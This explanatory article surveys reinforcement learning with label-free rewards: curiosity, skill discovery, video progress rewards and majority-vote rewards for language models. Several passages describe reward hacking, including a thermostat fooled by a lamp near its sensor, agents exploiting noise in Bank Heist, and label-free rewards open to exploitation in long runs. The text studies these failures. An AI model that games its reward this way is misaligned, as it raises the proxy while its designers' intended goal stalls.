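# Reward learning without ground-truth rewards: self-supervision, consistency, and the difficulty of interpreting what is learned

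## What is a reward without ground truth?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the *reward* that scores what it did, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In most applications, people decide what earns a high reward by writing a formula, comparing answers, or providing an answer key. Each of these methods brings *ground truth* into training, which is the correct answer, or the reward the designers would assign, taken from outside the model.

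Researchers also train agents and language models on rewards without ground truth. They compute the reward from how badly an agent predicted what it would see next, the order of frames in a video, how often a language model arrives at the same answer, how confident its predictions are, or how well a set of labels fits together. These *label-free* rewards cost little and can be used where no correct answers are available, but it is often unclear what they measure.

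Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At each step it observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that selects the action. It starts as random switching and, after many attempts, approaches something like "on below 70, off otherwise". A *rollout* is one sampled attempt at the task. For a language model, the policy is a neural network and the prompt replaces the temperature reading. The whole response usually counts as a single action with a single reward at the end, so a rollout is one response to one prompt.

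### How a reward changes a policy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. Policy-gradient methods sample some responses, score them, and shift the network's weights so that the better ones become more probable. For a prompt x and a sampled response y, the change to the weights θ is proportional to

A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the response under the current policy, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that response more likely. A is the *advantage*, which is how far the response scored above or below a baseline. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it.

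The baseline matters because rewards are noisy and often all of one sign. If every response earned something between 5 and 6, an update without a baseline would push up everything it sampled, and the useful differences would emerge only slowly. Subtracting a baseline that depends on the prompt alone leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less erratic. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and still common algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a language model for mathematics, replaced that network with a simple average. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question and computes

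Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

where rᵢ is the reward of response i. Suppose a group of eight contains two responses with reward 1 and six with reward 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two rewarded responses get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight had earned the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every advantage would be zero and the group would teach the model nothing. A usable reward therefore has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

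This update works the same way wherever the reward comes from. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), separates the reward source, which defines the score, from the optimiser, which determines how far the policy may move in response. An engineer can replace the answer key with any other number and run the same training loop. The loop will raise that number just as readily if it has no connection with good answers.

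### The penalty for drifting

Language models enter reinforcement learning with a great deal already learned from text, and unrestrained pursuit of a reward can damage it. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses. π_ref is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses sampled from π, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient β weights the KL penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

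For a fixed reward this objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Substituting the definition of KL and rearranging turns the objective into −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β · log Z(x), averaged over prompts. Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is maximized when the policy equals π_opt.

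The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Suppose the reference model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 0.5, the weight on A grows by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share rises to roughly 92%. This result is the same whether A is right or wrong. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, because the reweighting only multiplies the reference model's probabilities.

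Real training runs often depart from this formula. Lambert notes that many runs for reasoning models now drop the KL penalty, and where the penalty remains it can be weak. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. With that value and a reward of 0 or 1, the formula would multiply the odds of a rewarded response by e²⁵, about 70 billion. Real runs stop far short of this optimum, and the policy stays near its starting point in large part because its updates are limited in number and size.

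The formula also assumes that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. A score computed from the model's own answers breaks this assumption, because every update changes the answers used to compute the next score. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) handles this by holding the reward constant within each iteration and treating the closed form as a target that one update moves the policy partway towards.

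### Where rewards usually come from

The thermostat has a *programmed reward*, which means someone wrote a rule that computes the score from measurable facts. This works when success is easy to express in code, as in balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward can be 1 for every step the pole stays up. It fails for tasks like writing a helpful reply to a letter of complaint.

For tasks of the latter sort, developers train a *reward model*, a network whose scores serve as the reward. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The network learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of preferring response 1 over response 2 equals exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Under this formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established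 this method, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. A reward model can score any number of new responses, but its scores are still based on the annotators' preferences.

In mathematics, a more direct method is to check the response against a known answer. A program extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the stored solution, and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Training on this reward is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it is behind much of the progress in reasoning models. The scoring is automatic, but the method still depends on supervision because, as Yang and colleagues point out, extending the training to new tasks requires somebody to supply new answers.

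The most common reason for doing without ground truth is cost. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward-based training, describes human feedback as resource-intensive and hard to scale across domains. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) states that answer checks confine training to subjects such as mathematics and code, and that preference labels are expensive and open to exploitation.

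The other reason is that outputs can be hard to evaluate. Reasoning traces are getting longer, and on tasks near or beyond expert level, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors, according to Yang et al. As models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, He et al. expect reliable ground truth to become increasingly infeasible to obtain.

When labels are merely expensive, a developer can buy a few hundred and use them to test whether a label-free reward works. That test is impossible when nobody can judge the answers, so the reward is hardest to audit where the case for using it is strongest. Much of the evidence comes from the easier situation. For example, He et al. trained on mathematics problems with known answers, kept those answers out of the reward, and then used them to measure the effects of training.

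Current practice also still needs people. Lambert reports that model-written text has largely replaced human writing for training models to follow instructions. But leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still establish ground truth.

### What label-free rewards are computed from

One family of rewards is based on an agent's experience. An agent in a game or a simulated building can have a second network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and the reward can be the size of the prediction error. The agent then gets the most reward in situations it does not yet predict well, so this kind of reward is commonly called *curiosity*.

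A reward can also be learned from videos of someone completing a task. Later frames are usually closer to completion, so a network that learns the order of the frames can score an agent's progress without anyone labeling it by hand.

For language models, the reward is usually computed from the model's own output and is called a *self-generated reward*. It can measure agreement or confidence. With a majority-vote reward, which measures agreement, a response gets 1 if it matches the most common answer in its group. With self-certainty, which measures confidence, a response gets a higher reward the further the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform.

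The remaining kind works on a whole set of labels at once, such as true-or-false labels for a list of claims. A labelling is *coherent* if a pretrained model can predict each label well, given the other claims with their labels. An algorithm searches for a labelling with high coherence, and the labels it finds can then replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

The literature calls several of these rewards "intrinsic", although they differ greatly. Yang and colleagues observe that curiosity and confidence rewards can push a policy in opposite directions. A curiosity reward drives the policy towards unfamiliar states, while a confidence reward concentrates probability on what it already does. Results about one kind of intrinsic reward therefore may not apply to another.

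Some methods are borderline cases in this classification. Gorbett and Shirazi score a response by its average log-likelihood under a second, separate language model, on the assumption that text to which this verifier assigns high probability is likely to be correct or good. They argue that the verifier's independence prevents a model from raising its reward merely by agreeing with itself. However, a fluent falsehood would still score well if both models assigned it high probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) takes the reward from a model's natural-language judgements of the response. It reports that training on this reward performed comparably to label-based training on checkable tasks but was vulnerable to exploitation in long runs, and it recommends the method as a complement to verifiable rewards.

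Outside checkers belong in a separate class from majority voting. A compiler with a test suite can check whether a program works, and a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. He and colleagues count rewards of this type as unsupervised, alongside majority voting, because they need no stored solution or human score for each response. They give the example of indefinite integrals, where an antiderivative is hard to find but easy to check numerically at sampled points. The result of that check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, whereas a majority vote would show only which antiderivative the model produces most often.

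External checks are also imperfect. Tests may miss the case in which a program fails, and Lean can accept a valid proof of a formal statement that doesn't capture the intended theorem. But these errors come from how the test was specified, not from the policy's own beliefs.

### The proxy and the intended goal

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that training rewards in place of the intended one. The thermostat's owner wants a comfortable room, but its reward depends on a sensor reading. The reading normally reflects how comfortable the room is. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, however, the reading stays at 70°F and the reward stays at its maximum while the room gets cold. If a policy could move the lamp, training would favour putting it there. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while the intended quantity stalls or falls.

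Human preference scores and answer checks are also proxies. Annotators can favour a confident tone, and faulty reasoning can lead to a correct final answer. But both methods have the advantage of including some judgement about the intended goal. A label-free reward instead relies on an assumption to link it to the goal, such as that a model's consistent answers tend to be correct. That assumption may hold for one set of questions and fail for another.

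We therefore need to ask separately what such a reward encodes (which behaviour scores highest and what training on it produces) and whether that matches what the designers wanted. The majority-vote reward, by definition, encodes agreement with the answer the model currently gives most often. We can establish this, and even work out where training will lead, without knowing the correct answer to any question. Whether the most common answer is correct depends on both the model and the questions, and more samples from the same model cannot settle it. That requires outside evidence from an answer key for some of the questions, an executable test, or an expert.

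The word "unsupervised" can also mislead, because people shape these methods at many points. Yang and colleagues state that their category of rewards beyond human evaluation does not imply an absence of human influence, and that its tasks and environments still come largely from outside. For majority voting, someone chose questions with short answers that a program can extract and compare. Many general tasks have no suitable rule for counting two answers as the same, as He and colleagues note, which limits where voting can work. A reward learned from video depends on who selected the recordings, and if these are successful demonstrations, the selection already conveys what success looks like. A search for coherent labels may include consistency rules written by a person, such as that two contradictory claims cannot both be true. People also wrote the task prompt and most of the text from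 which the model first learned. When a label-free method produces good behaviour, some of the information about what counts as good may have come from these choices rather than from the reward.

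## How can an agent draw a reward from experience or video?

A curiosity reward needs no labels and is defined only in terms of the agent's own predictions, but its results still depend heavily on how people built the environment.

### Curiosity

A curious agent has two networks besides its policy. The first, φ, turns each observation x into a short list of numbers called *features*. The second, f, takes the current observation and the chosen action a, and predicts the features of the next observation. The reward is the squared size of the mistake:

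rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

The network f keeps training while the agent acts. Its errors shrink in places the agent visits often, so the reward there falls and the agent learns to go elsewhere.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. In nearly all of them the agents had no other reward, and the researchers used the game score only to measure results. They withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive is enough to produce a high score.

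The choice of φ made a large difference. When f had to predict raw pixels, the agents did badly in every environment, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. A fixed random network worked surprisingly well. So did *inverse dynamics features*, which come from a network trained to infer which action led from one observation to the next, and so tend to keep what the agent can affect. Curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games with inverse dynamics features and in 70% with random features. In Super Mario Bros., agents trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels. In Pong, with curious agents on both sides, the rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the emulator.

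Outscoring random play is a weak test, and in a few games the curious agents did worse than random. But in some games their scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the game score. Breakout shows how this can happen. Each brick that disappears leaves a more complicated wall, which f predicts less well, so hitting bricks brings more reward. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which f has seen many times, so dying brings little reward and the agent learns to avoid it.

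Burda and colleagues suggest, as a general explanation, that game designers set up their games so that a player who seeks out new things also makes progress. If that is right, the designers built much of the information about the goal into the environment. A warehouse is not laid out to make the most surprising thing in it the most useful, so a curious agent would have less to guide it there.

### Noise that never becomes predictable

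The curiosity reward measures prediction error, which can have causes other than novelty. Suppose one feature of the next observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every step, no matter how long f trains. A corridor that f has fully learned gives no reward. The agent therefore gets more reward by watching coin flips than by walking through familiar rooms to reach unfamiliar ones. The same problem arises in a deterministic world if f is too weak to learn the pattern or the agent sees too little of the scene.

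Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent that gets stuck watching a television that shows random channels. Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in their games, so they set up a test in a nine-room maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after a long run. The goal reward gave these agents a reason to leave the TV, so the result probably understates the problem for an agent with curiosity alone.

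One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, gave the prediction network a second output, σ̂², which estimates the variance of each feature it predicts. For one feature with prediction error e, the network minimises

½ · e² / σ̂² + (λ/2) · log σ̂²

A high σ̂² makes errors cheaper in the first term, and the second term charges for it. When the average squared error has settled at some value, the loss is lowest where σ̂² equals that value divided by λ. The agent's reward for that feature is then

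r = e² − η · σ̂²

With λ and η both set to 1, the coin flip has a squared error of 0.25 and an estimated variance of 0.25, so the agent gets no reward for it. In a new room, the error is large and the variance estimate should still be low, so the agent gets a reward for exploring.

This correction worked in tests with an artificial TV. In a small grid world, one action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent using ordinary curiosity then visited far fewer states, while one using the corrected version was almost unaffected. In Space Invaders and Super Mario Bros., where one action replaced the game frame with an unrelated photograph, the corrected version also beat two stronger curiosity methods, although both did better without the TV.

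The same researchers found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent with ordinary curiosity learned to leave and return endlessly while dropping dynamite, because f could predict neither the explosions nor the banks' new positions. Occasionally a bank reappeared on top of the car, which raised the score. As the score rose, the car covered much less of the maze. The corrected agent explored more of the maze but scored poorly. This weakens the evidence from the Atari study, since an agent that has stopped exploring can still raise its game score.

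Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of noise from the agent's ignorance. Variance estimates are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones a curious agent seeks out.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Skill discovery uses a reward that doesn't depend on surprise. The policy receives an extra input z, which the training program picks at random at the start of each attempt and which stands for the *skill* to perform. Another network looks at the states s the agent reaches and guesses z. The reward is

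r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability the guessing network gives to the correct skill and p(z) is the probability of that skill before anyone looks. With four equally likely skills, a guess at chance level earns log(0.25/0.25) = 0. If the network becomes 90% sure of the correct skill, the reward is log(0.9/0.25), about 1.28. Policy and guesser improve together, and the policy learns to go to different places for different values of z.

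If the guesses are as good as they can be, the average of this reward is the *mutual information* I(s; z), which measures how much a state reveals about the skill. The reward therefore depends on how distinguishable the skills are, not on how useful they are. A robot whose four skills are standing still in four different corners of a room can earn as much reward as one that has learned four errands.

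*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) proved that even a large set of distinguishable skills may not include the one a later task needs. The paper describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, these shares are three numbers that sum to 1, so each policy is a point in a triangle. The points that policies can reach form a convex shape with flat sides and corners. If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's expected reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its time share. This function is linear in the shares, so it always has a maximum at a corner, and every corner is the best point for some reward function.

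Skills that maximise mutual information also lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward, but they occupy only a few of the corners. Barring geometric coincidences, the number of distinct skills is at most the number of states, while the number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are at most 10 distinct skills and up to 1,048,576 corners. Asking for more skills than that only produces duplicates. An agent that picks the best of its skills for a new task will therefore be suboptimal for many reward functions.

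The skills are still a good starting point in a precise sense, which concerns their average. Suppose an agent starts from some distribution over states, ρ, and an adversary then picks the reward function. The agent adapts by moving to a new distribution ρ*, and its total loss is

(best achievable reward − reward under ρ*) + KL(ρ* ‖ ρ)

The first part of the loss is the *regret*, and the second penalises the agent for moving away from its starting distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the starting distribution with the smallest worst-case loss is the average of the skills' state distributions. Maximising mutual information is equivalent to finding the point with the smallest distance to the furthest reachable policy, much as a town with one fire station would place it to shorten the longest drive. However, the theorem assumes that an agent can move directly from one state distribution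 to another, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe this model of adaptation as somewhat unrealistic. Real agents adjust network weights and have to explore to find out what each adjustment does.

### Progress towards a goal image

For most robot tasks, people want a specific result, which they can show with a picture or video. Curiosity and skill discovery don't direct an agent toward any particular result.

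Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built a method called VIP in which the user supplies a goal image g, such as a photograph of the closed drawer. A network φ turns every camera image o into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and the similarity of an image to the goal is the negative distance between the two embeddings:

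S(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖

Paying the agent S(o) at every step would reward it for staying near the goal. VIP pays for the change in similarity instead:

R(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = S(oₜ₊₁) − S(oₜ)

If we add this up over an attempt of T steps without discounting, every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[S(o₁) − S(o₀)] + [S(o₂) − S(o₁)] + … + [S(o_T) − S(o_T₋₁)] = S(o_T) − S(o₀)

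The total reward is the final similarity minus the initial similarity. Suppose a gripper starts at distance 10 from the goal, moves to 6, slips back to 8, and ends at 1. Its rewards are +4, −2 and +7, which sum to 9, the same as for a direct path from 10 to 1. An agent cannot collect extra reward by moving back and forth, because it loses as much reward by retreating as it gains by returning to the same point. With discounting, the cancellation is incomplete. The reward is then the sum of a small reward for being near the goal, (1 − γ) · S(oₜ₊₁), where γ is the discount factor, and a potential-shaping term, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

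What this reward means depends on φ, which Ma, Sodhani and colleagues trained on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. Training treats the last frame of each clip as the goal and gives a reward of −1 for every step before it. The value of a frame is then minus the discounted number of steps that remain, and training pushes S to match that value. As a result, φ places two images close together if people usually get from one to the other quickly. VIP's reward therefore measures the reduction in the time a person would need to reach the state in the goal image, as far as that time can be judged from the images.

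The method transferred to robots that φ had never seen. In a simulated kitchen, a planner that searched for action sequences with high VIP reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and about 44% when it searched more widely. With several other image embeddings as the reward, a wider search often led to reward hacking and worse results. A real robot arm learned from about 20 demonstrations per task, with the VIP reward giving more weight to the productive moments. Compared with plain imitation on the same embedding, this raised success from 20% to 90% at folding a towel and from 10% to 60% at placing a toy melon, with ten attempts each.

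Goal images are sometimes awkward to produce, so *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to goals in words. It trained a text network to embed a description near the embedding of the matching final frame. Language goals transferred less well. A planner in the simulated kitchen succeeded 1.3% of the time using LIV's reward without further training, and 20% of the time after LIV was fine-tuned on annotated recordings from the same environment.

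### When the clock replaces the goal

Researchers can also skip the goal image and learn progress from the timing of frames. The simplest label is the fraction of the recording that has passed, so a frame 30% of the way through gets 0.3. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model to predict this label on an eleven-point scale from 0.0 to 1.0, using recordings of robots, people and simulated arms from 24 sources.

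The fine-tuned model predicted elapsed time only roughly. Its mean error on held-out recordings was 0.30, down from 0.38 before fine-tuning. If the eleven labels are equally common in the test set, answering 0.5 every time would give a mean error of 0.27. Yet Wu and colleagues improved imitation-trained policies in simulated tasks by using the model's scores as a reward. Accuracy at predicting elapsed time therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the reward is useful, partly because elapsed time doesn't always match progress.

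A one-minute recording might show a robot folding a towel in half, failing for thirty seconds to grip the next corner, and then completing the second fold.

| Time | State of the towel | Time label | Actual progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Flat | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| 20 s | Folded once | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 50 s | Folded once | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 60 s | Folded twice | 1.00 | 1.0 |

During the stall, the towel does not move but the label rises by half the scale. A network that sees one frame at a time can only average the labels, so it will put the once-folded towel at about 0.58. A network that sees a sequence of frames could make a worse error and learn that waiting brings the task closer to completion. If the training set contains only successes, every stall in it ends in success, so the network may keep predicting progress when a policy gets permanently stuck. This is an *optimism bias*, and training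 a policy on the reward would reinforce stalling.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, reduce the problem by training on pairs of frames in both orders. For frames u and v from a recording of T frames, the network learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

This is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. While the policy trains, its reward at each step is the predicted d between the previous camera image and the current one. The frames at 20 and 50 seconds in the table look the same, but the target is +0.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. If both orders are equally common, the best estimate is their average, 0, so standing still gets no reward. With only forward pairs, the average would be positive. Removing the backward pairs sharply reduced performance on two tasks in which grasps often fail, because the network counted failed grasps as partial success.

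The researchers tested TimeRewarder on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up a basketball and dropping it in a basket. Each task came with 100 videos of successful attempts. After 200,000 steps of interaction, the policies succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks, and on nine they beat policies trained on the benchmark's own hand-written reward. However, these runs also included a success signal from the simulator, which the researchers weighted at about ten times the largest early progress reward. They report that in a separate test without that signal, 200,000 steps produced only partial completion and no successes, but they don't specify which of the compared methods this covers. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that learned progress rewards can supplement ground truth than that they can replace it.

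TimeRewarder also has trouble when the same view appears twice in a task. A hand may look the same when it reaches for a drawer, four steps before the end, and when it withdraws, one step before the end. A network given single images will estimate the average, 2.5 steps, for both. Liu, Wen and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames so that it can distinguish the two moments.

### Scoring failed attempts

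A progress reward has to score attempts that go wrong, but recordings of successes contain few examples of failure. In *STEAM*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how well several methods handle real failures. They used episodes in which a human operator took control of a two-armed robot just as it was about to fail. A good score should be higher after the takeover than before it. They computed how often this was true for random pairs of frames, one from before the takeover and one from after, so chance is 50%.

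| Method | Higher score after takeover | Successes and failures sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| TimeRewarder | 65.1% | 88.3% |
| STEAM | 78.8% | 93.3% |

ReWiND is an earlier method that plays part of a successful video backwards to imitate a failure, so that the network trains on falling scores as well as rising ones. Rewinding alone barely beat chance at the takeover test. The comparison somewhat favours STEAM, because the researchers had to fit an extra network to convert the other methods' rewards into frame scores, which adds errors.

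STEAM uses forward and backward pairs, as TimeRewarder does, and adds a safeguard against overconfidence. It trains three networks from different random starting points and takes the lowest of their three scores. The scores tend to differ more on unfamiliar scenes than on scenes like those in the demonstrations, so taking the minimum mostly penalises unfamiliar scenes. In one towel-folding attempt where the robot had to retry the last fold, one network's score stayed near its maximum throughout, but the minimum fell well below zero. STEAM uses the scores to select which recorded frames a policy should imitate, rather than as a reward during trial and error. Towel-folding success was 72.7% with one network and 92.3% with three. Across four household and shop tasks, policies trained on STEAM's selection succeeded 83.5% of the time on average, against 58.8% for the best alternative.

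Yu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-RM*, address the time label more directly by changing the playback speed. They resample each demonstration so that it runs at changing speeds, which can include slow motion, fast forward and reverse. The network takes 32 frames and predicts how far each is from the first of them in the original recording. From these predictions the researchers compute a speed for every moment, which is about 1 at the typical pace of the demonstrations, about 0 in a stall, and negative when the task is going backwards. Independent annotators marked 24 mistakes in T-shirt-folding videos, and in 23 of them the predicted speed was lower than in productive stretches of the same video.

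Like STEAM, WARP-RM selects and weights training data. On a dataset with many slow and hesitant demonstrations, a robot trained by plain imitation folded 2 shirts out of 20, while one trained to imitate the moments WARP-RM favoured folded 19. A larger simulated test, in which robot arms put bottles in a bin, compared selection methods that each kept the same share of the data. Robots trained on data selected by ReWiND, which learns from elapsed time, binned 3.78 bottles per scene, compared with 3.77 for random selection and 4.53 for WARP-RM. Elapsed time was apparently no help in choosing data for this task, but the relative speed that WARP-RM uses was helpful.

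Reversed video can differ from real failures, which weakens every repair that depends on it. A shirt that slips from a gripper falls, but reversed footage of a robot picking up a shirt shows it settling gently onto the table. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reversed playback can be physically implausible and advise checking on each new task whether it resembles real failures closely enough.

### What the demonstrations supply

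The recordings used to learn frame-order rewards are a form of human supervision, although papers often call these rewards self-supervised or label-free because nobody annotates individual frames. People operated the robot for STEAM's 240 towel-folding demonstrations, and people wrote the control programs that solved each task in TimeRewarder's videos. Yu and colleagues trained WARP-RM on the 1,950 shortest demonstrations in their collection, which assumes that faster work is better.

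If someone trained TimeRewarder on videos of people unfolding towels, the same formula would reward unfolding. Choosing suitable recordings is easy for towel folding, but requires somebody who can recognise success.

### Learning the reward function itself

In all of these methods, people choose the formula for the reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead learned the reward function, using two loops. In the inner loop, a new agent learns over a lifetime of many episodes, rewarded only by the output of a reward network. In the outer loop, the program adjusts the reward network so that later agents collect, over their lifetimes, more of the true reward specified by the designers.

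In small simulated worlds, the learned rewards encouraged agents to explore first and then exploit what they had found. The rewards also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm and in worlds where actions had different effects, unlike the policy-transfer methods the researchers tested for comparison. They concluded that a learned reward can capture what to pursue, whereas a policy captures how to behave. If someone swaps the left and right controls, a policy of pressing left to reach the treasure will fail, but a reward for reaching the treasure still applies.

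The outer loop uses the true return of each lifetime to improve the reward network, so the network can't be trained on a task where nobody can measure success. Once the network is finished, the new agent can learn from it without ground truth.

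## How does a language model's agreement or confidence become a reward?

When a language model works on a mathematics problem, its reward has to come from its own output, as agreement among its answers or confidence in its predictions, because it has no next video frame to predict or recording of success to learn from.

The idea of using agreement as a reward comes from *self-consistency*, a question-answering technique that samples several responses to one question and returns the most frequent final answer. The usual explanation for why this works, given in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), is that a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong attempts seldom arrive at the same answer.

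### Paying for the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training reward. The title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of the test itself, without their answers. For each question, the program takes four steps:

1. It samples 64 responses from the current model.
2. It extracts the final answer from each and takes the most frequent one as the *pseudo-label*, which training treats as if it were correct.
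3. It gives a reward of 1 to a response that matches the pseudo-label and 0 to any other.
4. It updates the model with GRPO on 32 of the responses.

Suppose eight responses to one question end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 and 7. The pseudo-label is 12, so the four responses that match it earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO subtracts the group average, 0.5, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, also 0.5. The matching responses therefore get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1.

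If 12 is correct, an answer key would have produced the same update. If 15 is correct, an answer key would have given the two 15s an advantage of +1.73 and the other six responses −0.58. The vote instead gives the two correct responses the same negative advantage as the 9 and the 7, which makes them less likely.

A graded reward softens this by scoring each response as the fraction of the group with the same answer: 4/8 for each 12, 2/8 for each 15, and 1/8 for the 9 and the 7.

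| Final answer | Responses | Majority reward | Advantage | Graded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.96 |
| 15 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.250 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using more of the distribution, because a majority vote keeps only the most common answer and discards any information in the other responses. In the example, the graded reward distinguishes the 15s from the stray answers, but it still gives the 15s a negative advantage, and the four 12s still gain the most.

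Zuo and colleagues tested the majority reward on four benchmarks. AIME and AMC are American high-school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions with four options each. The figures show the percentage of sampled responses that were correct before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
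|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains in mathematics are large, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% is about eight problems. On MATH-500, training with the majority reward worked nearly as well as training on the true answers to the same test questions. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, the gains in accuracy fell with difficulty, from 45 points on the easiest level to 17 on the hardest. They concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to learn much from its own votes on the hardest problems.

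A trained model can become more accurate than the initial majority vote that supplied its first labels. A single response from a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher on AMC than the original model's majority vote over 16 responses. This is possible because the program takes a new vote each time a question comes up. An update on one question also changes the weights the model uses for all the others, so it can turn a wrong majority on another question into a right one.

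More surprisingly, the method also helps when most pseudo-labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pseudo-label was correct for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. A wrong response still gets the correct reward of 0 if it differs from the wrong pseudo-label, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Most responses did differ from the pseudo-label, because the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one accounted for only 16.6% of them.

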